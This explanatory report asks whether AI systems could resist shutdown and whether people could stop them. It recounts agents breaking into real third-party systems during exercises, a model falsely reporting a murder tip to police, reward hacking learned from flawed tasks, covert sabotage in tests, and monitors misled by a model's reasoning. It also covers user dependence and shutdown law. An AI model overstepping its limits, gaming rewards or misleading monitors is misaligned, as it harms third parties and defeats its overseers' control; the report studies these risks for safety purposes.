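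The investigators rarely saw agents try to deceive people. More than 7% of the records contained deliberately falsified output, but the examples they saw were easily noticed tests. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine those events, which might have involved other motives.

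### Incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up left them connected.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
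| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had a similar name to its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that it was using a copy of the internet, then realised it was wrong and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

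Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It did not find the models pursuing goals beyond the assigned exercises, coordinating with each other or trying to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop, which is roughly the opposite of resisting shutdown.

Mythos 5's behavior was the most worrying. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

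Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This resembles an AI persuading its overseer not to report a problem, although the overseer was another AI and Mythos 5 may not have been trying to persuade anyone. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

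Something similar happened after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Veiga reports that Meta disclosed a comparable case in August, and that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

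Milder cases have also occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, working around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for two months. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but cut off internet access for its internal evaluations.

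### Where the drive to finish comes from

One likely source of misbehaviour is training that rewards cheating. AI companies train models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks. If a task is impossible or its scorer is easy to fool, breaking the rules can be the only way, or the easiest way, for a model to earn a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that flawed tasks contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. When the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

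To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model misbehaved less before that training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the view that agents can learn to pursue high scores ruthlessly without learning to value survival. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents acquired their behaviour the same way, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents.

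### Whether it matters if the AI is playing a part

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, cites the 2025 tests in *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* to support the claim that "AI uncontrollability is already here". Besides the blackmail, it mentions an experiment in which models turned off an alarm that would have saved someone's life. Sceptics answer that the researchers invented the companies, planted the temptation and left the model few other ways to reach its goal. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude treated the scenario like a dramatic story gives this argument some support.

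The Next Web argues that role-play is a poor excuse, because the harm to the victim is the same. That is true of any single act, but knowing why a system acted also helps people predict what it will do next and work out how to prevent it. Clearer instructions should help if the model was confused, and different training should help if it had learned to imitate fictional villains. A model that wanted to survive might respond to either remedy by behaving well only while people were watching.

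Mythos 5 makes the role-play explanation less reassuring, because it attacked real systems while stating that they were simulated. If a model will do harm whenever it can convince itself that a situation is fictional, people can't rely on it to behave better in real situations. Anthropic initially accepted the model's account of what it believed, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said.

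A model that recognises a test might behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so test results could understate or exaggerate how badly models behave in real use. It might behave well because it expects people to check, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in some blackmail tests, or misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but the difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

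The incidents on real systems avoid some of these problems, but in those the agents were mostly trying to finish a task or get a better score. A system with a lasting plan to keep people from stopping AI would pursue that aim across unrelated tasks, even at the expense of its assigned work. Gemini's secret backup and the protection of other models come closer to such a plan, but both occurred in scenarios that researchers had written. The lack of evidence for such a plan is only moderately reassuring, as Bostrom's treacherous turn illustrates.

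The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that some AI systems work around limits to finish their tasks, at times acting dishonestly and seriously harming others. This could still interfere with a shutdown, as it does with Omohundro's chess robot. But most of the models in the maths test stopped resisting once they were clearly told that shutdown came first, whereas a system with a lasting plan would treat that instruction as another obstacle.

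## Whether people come to depend on AI too much to give it up

An AI that never resisted shutdown could still be hard to stop if the people responsible for it depended on it too much to give it up. They might be fond of it, have lost the skills it replaced, or run a business that relies on it. Most of the evidence is about how people feel about an AI or how much they use it, and much less shows how they manage without one. People can hate losing something and still get by, so strong feelings and heavy use are by themselves weak evidence of dependence.

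### A robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …*, tested how people react when a robot objects to being switched off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were helping to test an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

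The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants, picked at random, the robot said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared that it would stay dark. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. People who switched the robot off despite the plea hesitated for ten seconds on average, about twice as long as those who heard no plea.

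Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. The researchers also made the robot chatty and humorous with some participants and machinelike with others. People who met the chatty robot liked it more and felt more stress afterwards, but were not significantly more likely to leave it on. The robot's plea had a much clearer effect than its friendliness, although ten minutes may have been too short for people to grow attached to it.

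None of these people depended on the robot, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. They were also free to choose, whereas in two earlier experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe, someone in authority told participants to harm a robot. In one, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock available, though they felt uncomfortable about it. In the other, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer.

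An operator with written orders to shut down a faulty system is like the people with the hammer. One who has to use their own judgement is more like the students. If three operators in ten left a dangerous system running because it said it was scared, the safety procedure would have a serious weakness. Trained operators would probably do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

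In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, arguing that the old model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Many of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o itself. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week it went offline. According to the Free Press Journal, over 33% of the posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. OpenAI (2026) reports that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and wanted more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to another model.

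There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned its own return. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined AI assistants emotionally manipulating their users while taking on increasingly important tasks. GPT-4o did not need such a scheme. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing, and people tend to object when a company takes away a product they like. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can reverse the withdrawal of an AI that has no wish to survive.

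However, the protests only delayed GPT-4o's retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, partly because of the protests. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to recreate the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the models the company had adapted in response to GPT-4o's admirers, left ChatGPT less than a month later.

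The 0.1% figure understates how common the attachment was, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users could not have chosen it. ChatGPT also had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. Some of them may have suffered badly when OpenAI withdrew the model, but they could not keep it in ChatGPT because OpenAI controlled the service and was willing to disappoint them. Users' attachment can stop a company from withdrawing an AI only if the company cares more about keeping those users than about withdrawing it.

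In August 2025 OpenAI had little reason to stick to its decision, since it was replacing GPT-4o with a newer product and had not declared the old one too dangerous to use. Its reversal is better evidence of how it responds to unhappy customers than of what it would do in an emergency. The final retirement, however, was an easy test, because OpenAI had a substitute ready and nearly all users had already moved to it. Withdrawing a popular model without a replacement would be much harder, and a six-month delay could be too long if the model were dangerous.

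Loneliness could make such attachments stronger. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had about 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to socialise less with people and to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Either way, a lonely person would probably find a chatbot hard to give up.

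### Concern for the AI itself

Some people might refuse to switch off an AI because they think it would wrong the AI. This is different from dependence, since they might lose nothing themselves if the AI stopped. The six participants who didn't want to act against the robot's will had this kind of motive, even though the robot's objection was scripted.

AI companies disagree about how seriously to take the idea. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, although it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The ban covers only extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration and research. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI is not conscious and does not suffer. He also thinks that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make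 them very hard to control.

Suleyman's objection concerns what models would learn, but the robot experiment suggests people's reactions matter too. A model that had learned to speak up for its own welfare might resist shutdown more, and its operators might find its objections more moving. Neither effect would require the model to be conscious. If it were conscious, though, the operators' reluctance would be partly justified, and someone would have to weigh the harm to the AI against the danger of leaving it on.

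A ban on cruelty doesn't forbid switching a model off. A company can save a model's weights and run it again later, so a shutdown doesn't have to destroy anything. Someone who believes a model has interests could therefore accept a pause while its makers investigate a fault. They would have more reason to object to deleting the model or retraining it to have different goals.

### Handing over judgement

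The best data on how people rely on AI in everyday life come from *Who's in Charge?*, the study of chatbot use mentioned earlier. The researchers used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead people away from the truth or from their own values, and for circumstances that might make this more likely. The table shows some of the most severe categories, with rates from Anthropic's summary.

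| What the researchers looked for | What counted as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Handing over moral judgement | The user systematically leaves questions of right and wrong to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
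| Attachment | The user's sense of identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

Reliance is the category closest to dependence. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Even at the low rate of one in 2,500, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 like this. Fewer people would be involved if the same users kept coming back, as people who rely heavily on a chatbot presumably do.

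These rates are based on what people wrote, and someone who tells a chatbot that they can't get through the day without it may be right or may be exaggerating. The researchers found that most people in conversations with moderate or severe reliance had at least some other support. They could not test dependence directly by seeing what happened if a user lost access to Claude.

The study also fits the view that people can lose control even when no AI is trying to take it. Users asked Claude what to do, or asked it to write a difficult message for them, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic notes that they were not passive victims of manipulation. People sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives, and some regretted it at once because the words did not sound like their own.

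Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm of this kind. Their ratings fell below average once they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice about values or actions, but stayed high if they had come to believe something false. A company that trained its models to win immediate approval could therefore make people more reliant on them without meaning to, and users may then defend the result, as some did with GPT-4o. The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether people were changing how they used Claude or different people were sending feedback.

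*Who's in Charge?* does not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, for instance, can still reach the right port. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but it leaves out a kind of dependence that would matter if someone switched off GPS. Similarly, software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of potential disempowerment, yet a company whose programmers had forgotten how to work without AI might find it very hard to stop using it.

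### Whether doctors lose their skills

Medicine has some of the best evidence on lost skills, because hospitals record how well doctors perform. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres introduced such a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the results.

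The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

That is a large drop in so short a time, but it may not be entirely due to AI. The two groups of patients differed in some ways, such as the proportion of women, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. They did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may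 lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

A later Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when doctors give AI up. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who together performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

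| Doctors | Before using AI | While using AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after giving it up than before they used it. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often and two about as often. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. The results for the experienced group are compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

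Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that switched off its AI would have a difficult few weeks or months and then recover. Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls this a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, treats the Polish result as an early sign from a single study, which seems right.

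In all of these studies, the doctors were still doing the examinations. A hospital could become more dependent on AI if it also employed fewer doctors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women, in which AI support helped to find more cancers and reduced the scan-reading workload by 44%. If a screening programme cut its scan readers by the same proportion, it would keep 56 of every 100. To go back to the old method, it would have to increase their number by almost 80%. Because radiologists take years to train, it would be a long time before the programme could manage without AI, even if the remaining readers were as skilled as ever.

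AI might also replace doctors' judgement entirely. In another trial that Sánchez discusses, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with help from GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. If that were true of real patients, a hospital would have a good reason to let AI diagnose alone, and its doctors would get no practice. The colonoscopy studies can't show what would happen to skills that nobody had used for ten years.

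### What businesses would lose

Companies often describe their reliance on AI by the share of code it writes. Anthropic's figure of more than 90%, for example, shows how much the company uses Claude but not how much it would struggle without it. Its engineers might be able to write the same code in three times as long, in which case losing Claude would slow the company down. But the figure could be the same if they no longer understood the code well enough to change it, and then some of the work might have to stop.

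Outages give a better idea of what a sudden loss would do, although the clearest example did not involve giving up AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The disruption was extremely expensive, but Delta survived it, and a company with months of warning would probably cope far better. But if a dangerous AI had to be shut down immediately, its users might get no more warning than Delta did.

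An American investigation of Chinese models provides the most detailed recent evidence on replacing AI. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models that anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

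Those figures come from an earlier case, involving network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee gives a shorter time for replacing AI models themselves, which it says "can take months of work".

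The companies' own estimates of switching time are mostly shorter still. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

All of these estimates are for replacing one AI model with another. DoorDash would use just as much AI after switching, so its answer is good evidence that a company can give up a particular model but no evidence that it could give up AI. Easy replacement may even make giving up AI harder, because a company that can always switch to another model never has to find out how it would work without any.

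Airbnb, the short-term rental company, shows what giving up AI might involve. IANS reports that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If people handled these exchanges instead, and each took five minutes, Airbnb would need about 830 people working eight hours a day. That would be expensive, and customers might wait longer, but a large company could afford it. Airbnb would probably not give up AI without a strong reason, such as a regulator requiring it to.

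The same calculation comes out very differently for a service that lives depend on and that can't hire more staff quickly, such as the breast-screening programme. It would also change if every company had to hire at once. One firm can recruit 830 people, but thousands of firms doing so together would run short of workers, and their suppliers and banks might also have relied on the AI they had given up. Current evidence comes from companies that would give up an AI while everyone else kept theirs, so we can learn little from it about how society would cope if development or use stopped everywhere.

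Some companies may not know which AI models they depend on. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, Cursor customers who had decided to stop using Chinese models could have kept using one without knowing it.

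## Whether a government or company could stop a widely used AI system

A company that doesn't know which AI its products contain can't decide to switch that AI off. Even if it does know, someone has to notice that the AI is dangerous, others have to agree, and one of them needs the authority to stop it. They then have to reach every copy that matters, and the people who relied on the system have to manage without it.

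*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that an off switch is a practical safeguard for a model running on known computers, but only if people identify the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible and don't create a greater hazard by stopping them. The paper also distinguishes the legal authority to stop a system from the practical ability to do so. A hospital director may have the authority to turn off the scheduling system and the key to the server room, but these are of little use if nobody can draw up the next day's operating list by hand.

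Stopping an AI system may also leave the effects of its earlier actions in place. If it has sent 10,000 mistaken orders to suppliers, switching it off prevents further orders but doesn't recall the deliveries already on their way.

### Noticing the danger and agreeing about it

Shutting off an AI system can take less time than noticing that something has gone wrong. OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic took two months to notice that Claude had sent police a false tip, and a faster switch would not have helped.

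People also have to work out what to switch off. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update made the American trading firm Knight Capital send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff could see that something was wrong but not which program was causing it. One attempted fix, removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly, made the problem worse. Knight lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes, although it owned the system and had only eight servers to check.

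Automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. American stock exchanges suspend trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7% in a day, whatever the reason, and did so four times in March 2020. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and training stops automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Such limits work only for dangers that someone has thought to measure. A chatbot that slowly made its users less able to judge its advice would probably not trigger one.

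Agreement is harder when nobody knows who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND found that a key need was to identify the attacker correctly. Rogue agents might well attack from computers in a rival country, and a president who wrongly blamed that country could start a war while the agents kept running.

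### Authority to order a shutdown

A developer can generally withdraw its own model. A government needs a legal basis to stop someone else's model, but the law does not have to be about AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored access about four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that after ChatGPT was withdrawn from Italy, Italian programmers' output on the website GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools for getting round internet blocks. A single regulator was able to make a company withdraw a popular AI from a whole country within days, but ChatGPT kept running everywhere else, and determined Italians could still reach it.

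Laws written for AI mostly require companies to assess and report dangers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. The table compares some of the main measures with two international appeals from November 2026, which The Next Web and Al Jazeera reported.

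| Measure | What it provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine companies that refuse | A recall can't retrieve files that people have copied |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise hold it back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it | Signing is voluntary, and each company makes the initial judgement |
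| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty to be able to shut a model down |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | No duty to be able to shut a model down |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
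| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Asks countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year | Binds nobody |

Of these, the European code addresses the claim most directly, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks that include loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise not to release a model if they conclude it might manipulate people on a large scale, but they have an obvious interest in concluding otherwise. Sixteen companies made a similar voluntary promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

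The AI Act will also require some high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to let a human overseer interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, but requiring a button does not establish when the overseer should press it. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, most AI regulation has come from the states (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and Washington is still debating whether federal law should override theirs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants federal law to let the government stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this on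 behalf of the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. He expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but he prefers them to trusting the companies.

A company also has a financial reason to stop a system if courts make it pay for harm it could have prevented with reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that this liability is vital but can't ensure safety alone. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

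### Reaching every copy

The most capable American models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. ChatGPT users, for example, don't have the model on their own computers. OpenAI can therefore cut them all off without their cooperation, although it may need help from the companies whose data centres it rents.

Data centres are also natural places for a government to intervene because they are large, stay in one place and use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But cutting the power to one stops everything inside, which might include a hospital's records as well as the AI. A popular model also runs in many data centres at once. Stopping only the AI's own work is usually better. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company announced on 9 November 2026.

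Chips give governments some control over who can build AI. They are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, though Kapoor says AI has no equivalent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and governments could also track where chips go after a sale.

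Controlling AI chips is a weaker safeguard than controlling uranium, partly because people keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. If better methods cut the number needed by two-thirds each year, about 600 would be enough to train a similar model after three years, and a government would have to track far smaller buyers.

Running a trained model also takes much less hardware than training one. A compressed version of the same Llama model can run on a single server with eight chips. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to preventing the training of a successor than to stopping an existing model.

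Nobody can recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model are 405 billion numbers. At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a fast office internet connection could copy them in under an hour. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because each car is a single object, usually with a record of who owns it. Someone who returned a file of weights could keep a perfect copy, and so could everyone they had shared it with.

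Once an AI model's weights are public, neither its developer nor a government can easily stop people from using it. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The order affected the company's own service, but people could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own machines.

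Withdrawing a model would still have some effect. Large websites could remove its files, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and most businesses would probably obey a law against using it. These measures might end most of the model's use, but they would not be enough if the danger came from a few people who wanted to misuse it, or from copies that no longer needed anyone to run them.

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the company can still shut down the copies it runs, but it no longer controls every copy, and it may become impossible to recall them all. Amodei gave the security of Anthropic's weights as a main reason for delaying its next training run.

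### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if all this had failed. The RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, covers a scenario in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and threatens catastrophe. It examines three measures that one country could in theory take quickly and without other countries' agreement.

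The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Hitting even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would disable, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may be particularly well protected. The pulses could also badly damage the power grid, which would hurt people as well as the AI and might leave them less able to fight whatever survived of it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

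Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together, but it would also severely disrupt essential services. A complete shutdown would be very hard because the internet has so many routes and operators. Any copies already running could also keep running where they were.

The last option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would compete with it for computing power, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and destroy it. This could do much less collateral damage, but it is speculative. The new software might fail against a sophisticated opponent or get out of control itself.

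Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and plan together before a crisis. But he assumes an AI that no longer needs people to repair its machines, though all current systems still need them, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. His assessment is therefore good evidence that governments lack a dependable plan for the worst case, but it has little bearing on whether they could stop today's chatbots.

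### Managing without the system

For most AI systems that people might want to stop, the difficulty is what would happen to their users afterwards, since the systems have not escaped their operators' control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends maintaining independent fallback systems, retaining human expertise and testing the procedures for switching over.

A fallback for an AI system has to be independent of whatever went wrong with it. Extra copies of an AI keep a service going if one server breaks, but if the AI itself is the danger, people have more copies to switch off. If a hospital bought a second scheduling system from another supplier, both might use the same underlying model. A few trained clerks working from yesterday's list would be slower but safer.

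**Keeping skills.** The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Keeping a skill can require few extra staff. Suppose the breast-screening programme described earlier has cut its scan readers from 100 to 56. If they read a tenth of the scans without AI to stay in practice, the programme would need about 60 readers.

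Keeping enough readers is much more expensive. If the AI were switched off, the screening programme would immediately need 100 readers but have only 60. It could pay another 40 to stand by, which would use up nearly all the savings, or it could accept a delay and screen the women at highest risk first. The better choice depends on how long the shutdown is likely to last, but the programme can at least decide in advance which women would wait.

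**Rehearsing a shutdown.** Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any weaknesses it exposes. Engineers therefore have to build services that keep working when a server fails. A hospital could similarly run one ward without AI for a morning, with staff ready to turn it back on. Regular rehearsals would also provide the missing evidence of how well people cope without AI.

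If one hospital ward managed without its AI system for a morning's rehearsal, that would not show that the whole hospital could manage for a month, or that every hospital could do so at once. Rehearsals also cost money, so a business has a reason to skip them if its rivals do. Regulators could remove the competitive advantage of skipping them by requiring everyone to rehearse, much as they have required large banks to write plans for their own collapse since the 2008 financial crisis.

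But officials may not use a plan even when they have one. In March 2023, Swiss regulators had a plan ready for winding up the failing bank Credit Suisse. The government instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, because ministers feared that winding it up would set off an international financial crisis. Officials with a tested plan for switching off an important AI could also be too afraid of the consequences to use it. Testing the plan would help only if it had convinced them that the consequences were bearable.

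### What companies stopped in 2026

AI companies have shown they can stop some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced the pause.

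In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had praised the model's abilities in software engineering and science. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI had planned to put it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

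This was a real commercial sacrifice, but a short one, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It was also about the easiest kind of halt, because the company had a safety standard to compare the model with, it held all the copies, and no customers relied on the model.

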